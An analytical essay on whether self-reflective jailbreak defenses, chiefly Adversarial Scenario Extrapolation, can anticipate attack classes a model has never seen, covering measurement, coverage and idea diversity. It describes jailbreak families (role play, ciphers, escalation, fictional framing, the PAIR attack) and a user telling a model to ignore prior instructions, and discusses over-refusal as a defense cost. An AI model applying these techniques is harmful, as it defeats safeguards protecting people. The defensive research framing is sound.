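# Can Self-Reflective Defenses Anticipate Attack Classes the Model Has Never Seen?

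## What an unseen attack class is and what it means to anticipate one

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers then train it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, usually an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, and these divert it from its user's task. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, say that a jailbreak defeats the intent of the model's designer, while a prompt injection defeats the intent of its user. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking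 Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, instead treat jailbreaks as a special case of prompt injection. The distinction matters in practice because a defense that looks for harmful content has something to find in a jailbreak but may find nothing in an injected instruction to forward an ordinary email.

The usual account of why a model that has learned to refuse still complies comes from *Jailbroken* (2023), which proposes two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to be helpful as well as harmless, and penalize it for refusing harmless instructions, so a prompt can set one aim against the other. The second is mismatched generalization. A model learns its general abilities from far more varied text than the text used to teach it to refuse, so it can understand and carry out requests in forms for which it never learned refusal. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization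 Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, add that safety training probably makes harmful output less likely without removing the ability to produce it. These explanations are still partly conjecture. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and describes the specific reasons for failure as insufficiently understood. But if mismatched generalization is even roughly right, we should expect refusal to fail against new forms of attack.

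### Rewordings, combinations and new classes

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) divides a jailbreak into an exploit, which gets past the refusal, and a payload, which is the harmful request the exploit carries. An attack class is a family of attacks that work for the same reason, whatever harm they aim at, so putting a new payload into an old exploit does not create a new class.

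The smallest degree of novelty is a rewording of a known attack, and even that can get past a defense. *Do Anything Now*, a 2023 study of jailbreak prompts collected from the internet, found that detectors that screen prompts had some success but could be evaded by paraphrasing. A larger step is a new combination of known techniques. Shida and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. One technique succeeded in one of seven categories of harm on its own and in five when combined with others. The increase is large, though seven categories on a single model are a coarse measure. The largest step is a new class, an attack that works for a reason no known attack shares.

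It is hard to distinguish a new class of attack from a combination of known techniques. Maple and colleagues sort attacks by mechanism and put each prompt in exactly one category, so they set aside prompts that mix techniques with no dominant one. When an attack fits no category, they state what distinguishes it from the known families, propose a new branch, and search their collection for other attacks that rely on the same trick. They then reclassify everything with the new branch included, and keep the branch only if the revised scheme explains more than the old one did. A single example is therefore not enough to establish a class, so nobody can be sure when an attack first appears that it belongs to a new one.

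Whether an attack counts as a new class also depends on the classification scheme. Maple and colleagues have four top-level families, while *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) has seven, including a separate one for persuasion. An attack that forms a new class in a fine-grained scheme may count as a variant in a coarse one. Still, the classes reflect real differences between attacks. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) studied 35 attack methods and found that predictors of a jailbreak's success carried over only within an attack family, as one would expect if different families exploit different weaknesses.

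### Unseen by whom

Papers on defenses use "unseen" in at least three senses, and the weakest is the most common. In that sense, an attack is unseen if researchers kept it out of the defense's training data and used it only for testing. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector this way on attacks that try to extract an application's hidden instructions. The researchers trained the detector on three of four attack families and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each family. It caught 99.98 percent of the attacks on average, with no false alarms. That is a strong result, but all four families share one goal, and the designers knew all four when they built the detector.

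*AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defense that adjusts parts of a model's internals, went through a harder version of the test. It rejected 96.44 percent of attacks on average when trained only on plainly worded harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, and 96.58 percent when its training included jailbreaks. The attacks in the test again came from jailbreak families that the designers already knew.

An attack can also be unseen by the people who design the defense. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) partly meets this condition by giving the defender no jailbreak samples and no knowledge of the attack type. However, a designer who has read about an attack may still build against it without meaning to. In computer security, an attack is called a zero-day attack when defenders do not know the flaw or have no rule for it.

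The third sense concerns the model itself, and it matters most for a self-reflective defense, in which a model reasons about possible threats or judges its own output. Every model has a training cutoff, a date after which no new text entered its main training data. Jailbreaks circulate in public, and *Do Anything Now* had gathered 1,405 of them from 14 sources by the end of 2023. Any model trained on later web text may have trained on those prompts and the papers that explain them. If such a model produces a good list of the ways a request might be an attack, it may be recalling them from its training data. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports the same worry about benchmarks generally, that prior exposure can make a system seem to generalize better than it does. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) notes that the more prompts and methods are public, the harder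 it is to show that a model did not train on them.

A sound test therefore uses attack classes that first appeared publicly after the cutoff. That first appearance can be well before the first paper, since several important techniques circulated among practitioners before any indexed publication described them. Developers also continue safety training after the cutoff, so the tester needs to know when that ended too. Piet and colleagues observe that safety training in deployed models often lags the latest attacks by months or more, which gives testers time to use attacks the training doesn't yet cover.

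A new attack prompt made by an old method still belongs to an old class. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) proposes renewable safety benchmarks, and MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps its benchmark's attack prompts private. Both measures make it less likely that a model has memorized the test items, but they don't ensure that the attacks belong to new classes, and MLCommons states that its benchmark covers only known ones. A later date doesn't ensure that an attack's class is new either. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of a dated collection of jailbreaks, and its miss rate rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent over nine months. They attribute most of this rise to gradual drift, which they distinguish from the arrival of completely novel attacks. A tester therefore has to check both the date of an attack and why it works.

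### Three meanings of "anticipate"

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) compares research ideas from people with ideas from language models. It reproduces a proposal for a defense called Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation, in which a model invents attack scenarios before it answers. The proposal's premise is that this will improve the model's ability "to anticipate and counter novel adversarial strategies". That could be true in quite different ways.

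The model might have foresight, meaning that its list of threats includes the attack class before it appears, described specifically enough for an outsider to match the two. Vague entries such as "The user may be trying to trick me" should not count, because they fit every jailbreak and so don't predict any particular one. Foresight is the most demanding of the three claims, but also the easiest to check, because anyone can read the list.

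Or thinking about threats might simply make the model more cautious, so that it resists attacks it never named. The list could then help even if every entry were wrong. If so, a general warning to be careful should work about as well as the list, and the model should also refuse more harmless requests. Something similar may already happen without a list. Three of the eight systems in the MLCommons benchmark gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when testers made the harmful request directly. Maple and colleagues think genuine robustness, a failure to interpret the altered prompt, or measurement error could explain this. A habit of refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak could also explain it.

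The remaining possibility is recognition, in which the model detects the harm whatever form the attack takes because it examines the payload or its own answer and ignores the exploit. This requires no forecast, but the harm must be visible. *DoubtProbe* (2026) puts self-defense methods among those that depend on judging meaning, and calls that group fragile when the attack targets the recovery of meaning itself. Prompt injection raises a separate difficulty because the same action, such as deleting a file, can be harmful or harmless depending on who asked for it.

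Only foresight is anticipation in the ordinary sense, though the other two could protect a model just as well. Any of the three could explain a low rate of successful attacks. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to compare attacks on the list with attacks it missed, test the same model with only a general warning, and count refusals of harmless requests.

### When the model reflects

Reflection can take place before, during or after an answer, or in training. *Chain-of-Thought Driven Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation for Robust Language Models* (2025) has the model generate attack scenarios around a request and devise a defense against each before it answers. The paper compares this method with several others that use reflection at different points. In RAIN, the model scores its own partial answer as it writes and backs up when the score is poor. LLM Self Defense gives the finished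 answer to a model and asks whether it is harmful. Constitutional AI, from Anthropic, uses reflection in training. The model criticizes and rewrites its answers using written principles, and the developers train it on the results.

When a defense acts limits the kind of anticipation it can offer. A check on the finished answer depends on recognition and gains nothing from guessing the attack beforehand. A list drawn up before the answer could show foresight, but it could also work only by making the model more cautious. Some methods fit more than one category. Deliberative alignment, for example, trains a model to reason explicitly about safety before it answers. Shida and colleagues describe it as part of the defenses of gpt-oss-20b.

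### How researchers measure a defense

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden output or action. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that this rate can obscure how it was measured. Many studies count goals instead of attempts, and score a goal as reached if any one of many attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A 1 percent chance per attempt becomes 98 percent over 392 attempts, the number of samples that one well-known study drew for each prompt. The number of attempts is therefore part of the result, as when the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) states that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the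 time when given ten attempts.

Most studies use an automated judge, often another language model, to decide which attempts succeeded. If the true success rate is *a*, and the judge correctly flags a share *t* of real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of failures, the expected measured rate is *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time, scored by a judge that is right 80 percent of the time on each. The measured rates are 60 and 46 percent, because the judge wrongly flags more failures than it misses successes on the first system and does the reverse on the second. Studies also differ in what they count as success, with some including any answer that is not an outright refusal and others only an answer that fulfills the harmful purpose.

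A defense can always lower the attack success rate by refusing more requests, so that rate means little without the rate of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The version of AttentionSwitch trained without jailbreaks let 98.52 percent of benign requests through but had an over-refusal rate of 10.32 percent. The two figures probably differ because over-refusal tests tend to use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A defense that was merely cautious would wrongly refuse these requests most often.

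Finally, evaluations differ in whether the attacker can respond to the defense. A static evaluation runs a fixed set of attacks written without regard to the defense. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack based on how the defense works or responds. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 published defenses, and they argue that only this kind of test supports a claim of robustness. An adaptive attack need not be novel. Nasr and colleagues carefully applied existing ideas and did not propose a fundamentally new attack. A static test can also include a newly published class. Passing such a test shows that a defense can handle one set of unfamiliar attacks that were not designed to defeat it.

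## Imagining threats before answering

Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation, or ASE, makes a model list possible attacks before every answer. Md Rafi Ur Rashid of Pennsylvania State University and colleagues presented it in January 2026 at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, in *Chain-of-Thought Driven Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation for Robust Language Models*. The method needs no training because a developer wraps each query in a fixed series of prompts. Rashid and colleagues claim that the model will give a guarded answer "regardless of the novelty of a threatful prompt", and that even an attacker who knows about ASE cannot eliminate its reasoning steps. If the claim about novelty were true, ASE would protect against attack classes that nobody has seen.

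### The three steps

The first prompt contains the user's query and a request for three hypothetical scenarios in which that query could be part of an attack and produce an inappropriate response. The second is a request for a defensive strategy against each scenario. The third repeats the original query, with a request for "a careful and defended response" based on the model's analysis. The first two outputs are meant to stay on the developer's server, so the user sees only the answer.

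Suppose a user asks how to track the location of a phone. Most people who ask this have probably lost their phone, and a flat refusal wouldn't help them, but the same information could help a stalker. At the first step, the model might write that the user could be a jealous partner posing as a worried parent, that the conversation could drift from lost phones toward secret monitoring, or that the user could present the request as research for a detective story. At the second step, it might decide to explain only tools that work on the user's own phone or with the other person's consent, to judge each later question by its content, and to apply the same limits to fiction. The model could then describe the finding service built into most phones, explain how family members can agree to share their locations, and decline to explain covert tracking.

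Rashid and colleagues also express the method as a product of probabilities. Let *x* be the query, *s* the list of scenarios, *d* the defensive strategies and *y* the answer. Then

*p*(*s*, *d*, *y* | *x*) = *p*(*s* | *x*) × *p*(*d* | *s*, *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*, *d*)

The left side is the probability that the model, given the query, writes this list, these strategies and this answer. The right side is the product of the probability of the list given the query, the probability of the strategies given the query and the list, and the probability of the answer given the query, the list and the strategies.

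This equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any text a model writes before an answer, so it is not evidence that the defense works. Without ASE, the model draws its answer from *p*(*y* | *x*). ASE helps if also conditioning on *s* and *d* shifts probability away from harmful answers. The query *x* appears in all three factors, which affects what an informed attacker can do.

Despite their method's name, Rashid and colleagues explain it mainly by caution and only secondarily by foresight. They write that the first step does not aim to predict the attacker's intent perfectly, which they regard as often intractable, and that even a wrong list puts the model in a conservative, risk-aware state. They call this effect momentum and define it as "a cognitive bias toward caution".

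### Results on known jailbreaks

Rashid and colleagues tested ASE against jailbreaks using JailBreakV-28k, a 2024 collection with about 20,000 text prompts that carry over existing attacks from other models. The prompts were fixed in advance, so this was a static evaluation. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 judged whether each answer was safe. The researchers counted unexplained one-sentence refusals separately, as outright rejections.

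| Model | Unsafe answers, undefended | Unsafe answers, with ASE | Outright rejections, undefended | Outright rejections, with ASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.25% | 0.68% | 88.27% | 10.89% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.53% | 2.20% | 71.35% | 3.95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.43% | 3.15% | 23.23% | 18.06% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 79.52% | 5.97% | 13.50% | 6.63% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.79% | 9.87% | 17.48% | 0% |

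The drops in unsafe answers from Llama, Gemma and Mistral are far too large to be explained by judge errors or a lucky run. Gemma went from answering about four in five attacks unsafely to about one in seventeen. ASE clearly helped models with weak built-in defenses resist known jailbreaks.

The smaller figures deserve less trust. Outright rejections under ASE are 4 percent or less in the paper's abstract, but in the table only Claude and Mistral have rates that low. Claude's unsafe rate is below 1 percent in the text but 2.2 percent in the table. The three figures for undefended Mistral add up to 105 percent, so at least one is wrong. If only the unsafe rate is wrong, it should be about 57 percent, and the improvement under ASE would still be large. Rashid and colleagues also acknowledge that the cost of using the models kept them from repeating each experiment to check statistical significance.

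All five models date from 2023 or 2024. Many newer models already reason before they answer, so ASE might help them less. ASE also requires the model to write two extra pieces of text for every query, including harmless ones. A version that merges the first two steps reduces this overhead and, according to Rashid and colleagues, keeps most of the protection.

### How much simpler prompts achieve

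Older defenses also try to make a model more careful through prompting alone. Intention Analysis prompts the model to identify the user's underlying intention before it answers. Goal prioritization instructs the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness when the two conflict. A self-reminder adds a sentence or two around the query, instructing the model to answer responsibly.

Rashid and colleagues ran Intention Analysis and goal prioritization on GPT-4o and Claude. On GPT-4o, Intention Analysis reduced unsafe answers to 0.96 percent, compared with 0.68 percent for ASE, a difference of about 56 prompts in 20,000. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 200 would add about half a percentage point to either figure, which is more than the difference between them. The GPT-4o results therefore provide little evidence that listing threats stops more attacks than asking about the user's intent.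 The gap on Claude was somewhat wider, with 3.42 percent for Intention Analysis and 2.2 percent for ASE. Goal prioritization did worse on both models, at 3.33 percent on GPT-4o and 7.43 percent on Claude.

The comparison leaves out Llama and Gemma, which failed most often without a defense and where a difference between the prompts would have been easiest to see. On Mistral, ASE was compared with two versions of the model that other developers had trained with Constitutional AI. These gave unsafe answers to 58.46 and 28.2 percent of the attacks, against 9.87 percent for ASE. ASE clearly did better, but because both alternatives relied on training, the result doesn't show whether a simpler prompt would have done as well.

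ASE's main advantage on GPT-4o was fewer flat refusals. The model flatly refused 97.44 percent of the attack prompts with Intention Analysis and 10.89 percent with ASE. In most cases, ASE probably replaced a short refusal with a longer, explained one. It pushes the model to write a detailed reply, which Rashid and colleagues say generally contains a soft refusal, the reasons for it and an offer of other help. Such a reply counts as safe. A user who asked out of curiosity may well prefer the explanation, but neither kind of refusal helps an attacker.

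These figures also don't measure over-refusal, because they come from attack prompts that a model ought to refuse. Rashid and colleagues tested harmless tasks using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and summaries of news articles. MMLU scores rose slightly and the summaries stayed about as good as before. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but neither task is designed to test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as the question about a lost phone. ASE could over-refuse those requests, as one version of AttentionSwitch did, without lowering either score.

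### The claim about novelty

The jailbreak test can't show that ASE works regardless of whether an attack is new, because nobody established that any attack in it was new to the models. JailBreakV-28k reuses existing attacks, and attacks of this kind had circulated publicly since at least 2023. The results are also averages over the whole collection, which matter less for a question about unseen classes than how the failures are distributed. Llama's remaining 3.15 percent of unsafe answers could be scattered across many classes or come from one class that beat the defense nearly every time.

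Rashid and colleagues support the claim mainly with an argument. Defenses that ask a model to detect harmful queries depend on what it learned about such queries in training, so they offer limited protection against new ones. They argue that ASE avoids this dependence because it makes the model careful with every query, even one that doesn't look suspicious.

The argument has some force, since a model can be cautious in general without forecasting the attack correctly. But at the third step it must still identify which parts of a possible answer would do harm, and it can't do this if an attack disguises the harmful request well enough. Rashid and colleagues also note that ASE is limited by its reliance on the model's internal knowledge and associations, which can be less precise in small models such as Mistral 7B. If that is right, we should expect the method to be weakest on attack classes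 missing from that knowledge, and unseen classes are the most likely to be missing.

In the paper's main worked example, GPT-4o lists a false professional pretext, gradual escalation over several messages, and a fictional frame. All three are sensible, but anyone who followed jailbreaks in 2024 would have known them already. This looks more like recall than prediction, though one example isn't enough to be sure.

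The results by model give only mixed support to the idea that knowledge limits ASE. Mistral had the highest unsafe rate with the defense, but it also started from a high rate. The defense reduced Mistral's unsafe rate to about 16 percent of its original level, compared with 21 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a more capable model, and 5 percent for Llama. Claude's figure may be higher because the few attacks that succeed against it without the defense are unusually hard to stop. We can't learn much about the role of knowledge from five models with such different starting rates.

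The results on tasks that involve no jailbreak are more revealing. On 437 TruthfulQA questions, which are designed to elicit common misconceptions, ASE raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers from 74.37 to 92.45 percent and Llama's from 62.47 to 88.33 percent. It also lowered the toxicity of GPT-4o's text completions from 35.2 to 5.5 on a 100-point scale. Rashid and colleagues take this breadth as evidence that the method transfers across threats, but it could equally mean that much of the benefit comes from something other than anticipating threats.

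The MMLU results support that possibility. GPT-4o's score rose from 78.18 to 82.04 percent and Claude's from 71.72 to 76.75 percent. The list can't have helped by predicting an attack, because ordinary exam questions don't contain any. Rashid and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning directs more attention to the task. If so, some of the protection against jailbreaks may also come from reasoning for longer, whatever the reasoning is about. None of their tasks tests prompt injection, so their evidence that the defense works broadly doesn't cover it.

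### The claim about informed attackers

Rashid and colleagues contrast ASE with safety instructions in a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. A user can try to cancel the safety instructions by telling the model to ignore everything that came before. The claim is correct in the literal sense that nothing the user types can prevent ASE's first two steps from running, because the developer's software sends them to the model as separate requests.

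An attacker can try to get past the defense without removing its steps, because the query appears in every factor of the equation. The model reads the attack when it lists threats, when it devises defenses and when it answers. An attacker who knows this can try to influence what the analysis contains or how much weight the model gives it at the end. Keeping the analysis on the server makes this harder because the attacker can't read it, but the attacker can still learn from the final answer.

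*AdvChain* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a snowball effect in models trained to reason about safety, in which small deviations grow as the reasoning continues and end in either harmful compliance or excessive refusal. The paper attributes this to how developers train those models. ASE involves no training, so the effect may be weaker or absent there. But ASE also builds each step on the one before, so a poor list of threats could lead to poor defenses and then to a poor answer.

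Rashid and colleagues also tested ASE with PAIR, an attack introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). PAIR uses one language model to attack another, querying the target repeatedly and refining the prompt each time. It often produces a jailbreak in fewer than twenty queries. Rashid and colleagues report the results in an appendix, which they cite to support their claim that ASE withstands informed attackers.

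PAIR is a harder test than a fixed list of prompts because it adapts to the target's responses. But it is a general-purpose attack that predates ASE, so it wasn't designed around the three steps. Resisting PAIR is therefore weaker evidence than resisting an attacker who has studied ASE to defeat it. Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 defenses with attacks tailored in this way, including several defenses that worked by prompting.

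### Separating foresight from caution

ASE could succeed without any foresight, because its third prompt includes an instruction to be careful, which is a kind of self-reminder, and because the model has already written a good deal of text by then. A researcher could test whether the scenarios matter by replacing them with irrelevant ones of equal length and keeping everything else the same.

Shuffling the lists of scenarios and defenses between queries is one way to test whether their content matters. Each query would arrive with a list that the model had written for another query, so the question about tracking a phone might follow three threats about cheating in exams. If unsafe answers became common again, the content would matter a great deal. If they stayed as rare as before, it would hardly matter, and the result would have to come from caution or extra reasoning.

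A further condition would use neutral text of the same length, such as a plan for a garden, in place of the scenarios and defenses. Let *u*₀ be the rate of unsafe answers without any defense, *u*ₙ the rate with neutral text, *u*ᵢ the rate with irrelevant threats and *u*ᵣ the rate with the model's own list for the query. The total benefit then splits into parts:

*u*₀ − *u*ᵣ = (*u*₀ − *u*ₙ) + (*u*ₙ − *u*ᵢ) + (*u*ᵢ − *u*ᵣ)

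The first difference on the right measures the combined effect of the extra text and the final instruction to be careful. The second measures the effect of thinking about threats in general, and the third measures the effect of thinking about threats that fit the query. For Llama the total is 59.28 percentage points, and the published results don't show how much each difference contributes.

Rashid and colleagues compare ASE with an undefended model and six other defenses, none of which supplies irrelevant scenarios. Intention Analysis probably comes closest to a control, because it makes the model think about a query without listing attacks, and it did nearly as well as ASE on GPT-4o. There is also a rough reason to doubt that naming the attack provides most of the protection. If lists that missed the attack gave no protection, the lists would have had to name it in about 95 percent of the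 cases where undefended Llama failed, which is a lot to expect of three scenarios.

Shuffling assigns lists to queries at random, which avoids a problem with the easier method of comparing the attacks named in the lists Llama actually wrote with the attacks they missed. That comparison could mislead, because the attacks a model names may be the famous ones it was likely to refuse anyway. But a vague list fits almost every query, so someone who doesn't know the outcomes would need to check which of the shuffled lists happened to describe the attack after all.

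Even if listing relevant threats had a large effect, that wouldn't prove foresight, because under ASE the model reads the query before it writes the list. It may just be describing the attack it has read, which is closer to recognition. A strict test would use unseen attack classes and have the model write its list before seeing the query.

### What an imagined threat is worth

In their acknowledgments, Rashid and colleagues call their idea an offspring of a 2024 study by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University, which compared research ideas from human experts with ideas from a language model. They also credit the Stanford group's "AI system research". This suggests a language model may have come up with the defense, but the wording doesn't confirm it.

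*The Ideation-Execution Gap*, the group's follow-up from June 2025, examined what happens when people carry out such ideas. Si and colleagues randomly assigned 24 ideas from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human experts to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each on the work. Reviewers then scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from. On a ten-point scale, the average effectiveness score for the model's ideas fell from 6.0 before execution to 4.1 afterward, while the average for the experts' ideas stayed at 4.8. The drop was significantly larger for the model's ideas, although the difference between the two groups after execution wasn't statistically significant when each idea was counted once.

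Only six of the 43 projects concerned safety, and ASE has its own results, so these averages don't show how well ASE works. They do suggest some caution about the lists ASE produces, because a threat scenario is also an idea, and people can't tell from reading it whether the attack would work.

Peng, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, compared scenarios that a language model made up with scenarios they found by examining a target model's internals, and measured how much each kind helped existing jailbreak methods. The scenarios found in the internals raised average attack success by up to 18.2 percentage points. In one comparison, on the model Qwen3.5-9B, the made-up scenarios lowered it by 0.6 points on average. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because 18.2 is the best result across several models. A scenario that doesn't help an attacker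 might also still make a defending model more careful. But if the pattern holds more widely, a model asked to imagine attacks may mostly list situations in which its refusals already hold, and leave out the ones in which they fail.

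## How much of the attack space an imagined list covers

When a model imagines three attacks before it answers, its list will sometimes miss the attack it faces. The protection the model gains depends on how often the list includes that attack and how well it does when the attack is missing. The factorization of Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation (ASE) expresses this dependence exactly.

### A coverage formula

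Take a query *x* that carries an attack. The model writes a list of scenarios *s* with probability *p*(*s* | *x*), then some defenses, then an answer. Let *B*(*s*, *x*) be the probability that the answer is safe given that list, averaged over the defenses the model might write. The chance of blocking the attack is the average of *B* over every list the model might have written:

*P*(block | *x*) = Σₛ *p*(*s* | *x*) × *B*(*s*, *x*)

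Now divide the possible lists into those that contain something close to the real attack and those that don't. Call the total probability of the matching lists *c*, for coverage. Let *b*₁ be the average of *B* over the matching lists and *b*₀ its average over the rest, weighting each list by its probability. The sum becomes

*P*(block) = *c* × *b*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *b*₀

Averaging over many queries gives the same formula for a whole attack class. The formula holds by definition, so it can't show that ASE works, but it shows what a claim about unseen attacks has to assume.

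Both *c* and *b*₁ depend on what counts as "close to the real attack". If vague entries count, *c* is 1 for every jailbreak and *b*₁ is the overall blocking rate. A stricter criterion lowers *c* and should raise *b*₁. Anyone reporting coverage therefore has to set the criterion before looking at the results.

Suppose a model blocks 99 percent of attacks when its list matches the attack and 60 percent when it doesn't. For a familiar class with *c* = 0.9, it blocks 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 95 percent. For a new class with *c* = 0.1, it blocks about 64 percent. Most of that 64 percent comes from *b*₀, the model's resistance when the list doesn't match.

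An attacker who can always find an uncovered class faces only *b*₀, so each try succeeds 40 percent of the time. The probability that at least one of ten independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99 percent, compared with about 39 percent against the familiar class. Real tries may not be independent. If the model always resists the same six out of ten uncovered attacks, repeating one of those six never succeeds, and the attacker has to vary the attack.

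Average coverage can therefore be misleading. A list that always matches nine of ten equally common attack classes and never matches the tenth has an average *c* of 0.9 and blocks 95 percent of a mixed test set. An attacker who discovers the tenth class still gets through 40 percent of the time.

We can't determine *c* from the published results for ASE. With ASE, Llama 3.3 gave unsafe answers to 3.15 percent of the jailbreaks, so (1 − *c*) × (1 − *b*₀) can't be more than 0.0315. If *b*₀ was 0.6, the lists must have matched at least 92 percent of the attacks. If *b*₀ was 0.9, the minimum falls to 69 percent, and if it was 0.97, the minimum is zero.

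*Trust Me, I Can Handle It* (Rashid, Wang and colleagues, 2025), another version of the ASE paper, suggests that a defense's success depends on more than coverage. When GPT-4o wrote its scenarios and defenses in one step instead of two, its rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.68 to 2.85 percent. Both variants ask for three scenarios, so coverage was probably similar. The difference more likely comes from how thoroughly the model worked through the list.

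### How often models repeat themselves

Asking for a longer list can raise *c*, but only slightly when each scenario is very unlikely to describe the attack class. Suppose each scenario independently has probability *q* of describing a given class. Then a list of *k* scenarios includes that class with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. If *q* is 0.3, three scenarios include it 66 percent of the time and thirty almost always. If *q* is 0.001, three include it 0.3 percent of the time and thirty only 3 percent. Longer lists also slow the response. Rashid and colleagues report that even three scenarios and their defenses raised GPT-4o's average response time in a summarization test from about 2 seconds to 7.

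So it matters how far a model's ideas range beyond the ones it produces most often. The best-known evidence comes from the Stanford study that inspired ASE, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). Its agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated 4,000 research ideas on each of seven topics, including safety. Its prompt included the titles of its earlier ideas and instructions not to repeat them, but only about 200 of the 4,000 were not duplicates. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch, and the total number of distinct ideas leveled off.

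Expert reviewers rated the agent's top-ranked ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average, compared with 4.84 for ideas from human researchers. A model can evidently produce surprising ideas and still have few distinct ones, so one imaginative list of threats is weak evidence of how much of the attack space the model can reach.

The figure of 200 is probably too low. The researchers counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea on the topic exceeded 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same numerical representation. They chose the cutoff by inspecting examples, but they compared each new idea with thousands of earlier ones. If the measure wrongly matched one pair of different ideas in a thousand, and the errors were independent, it would reject about 86 percent of genuinely new ideas once there were 2,000 earlier ones. False matches may explain part of the plateau, though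 I still expect heavy repetition from a model that had to be told what it had already written.

A larger study, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. If their lists of threats are also this similar, merging lists from several models would add less coverage than one might hope.

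*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that these numbers exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request score high just because they share a topic and a format. Even when the answers expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent of pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. In their revised paper, Jiang and colleagues describe their baseline, which paired answers at random, as only a reference for the scale.

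The pattern that Schaeffer and colleagues found is more useful here than the overall score. They collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, and 80.5 percent of the answers compared time to a river. The other comparisons were each rare, and most of them appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. That is mildly encouraging for ASE, which also asks for several ideas. If ASE's lists of attacks followed the same pattern, they would nearly always include the most famous technique and occasionally include an obscure one.

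Changing the prompt helped somewhat. In one version, the researchers told the model to consider what most language models would write and then choose something else. Across twelve topics, the strongest rewordings cut the most common idea's share from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers a labeling model could classify. The effective number of ideas, meaning the number of equally common ideas that would give the same spread, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that change wasn't statistically significant. Prompting for unusual threats might therefore make a model list its most common threat less often without adding many new ones.

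None of this shows that people would do better, since people also compare time to a river. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, compare people and models on product ideas and report that separate model sessions tend to produce less diverse ideas than separate people. This is the relevant comparison for a defense, because a model's list has to anticipate the ideas of many attackers who think independently.

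Newer models are also biased toward combining existing work. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave nine models the abstracts that had probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers and asked for a new idea. Between 47 and 64 percent of the models' ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12 percent of the human ideas. The prompt asked for gaps across the supplied papers, which may have encouraged this, but the difference is large and suggests that a model asked for new attacks will mostly combine old ones.

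### Whether new attacks recombine old ones

A model's tendency to recombine known attacks would matter much less if attackers did the same. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) proposes that new jailbreaks are mostly recombinations of a limited set of older skills, such as adopting a persona or disguising a word. It tests this by describing the skills in attacks from before a certain date and checking how well they account for later ones. If the hypothesis is right, a model that knows past attacks well could anticipate many future ones.

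Collections of real attacks suggest that skilled attackers reuse and combine known techniques. Most of the jailbreak conversations behind *Guarding the Guardrails* received more than one technique label, and role play appeared 331 times as part of a combination. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who attacked deployed safeguards. Some use a single mechanism, others combine several, and 19 use ciphers.

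But labels from a fixed scheme can only describe an attack as a mixture of known techniques. Neither collection was split by date, so neither shows that someone could have described the later attacks using only the earlier skills. It is easy to overestimate this in hindsight, because a skill as broad as "changes the context of the request" would account for almost any jailbreak, including one that worked for an entirely new reason.

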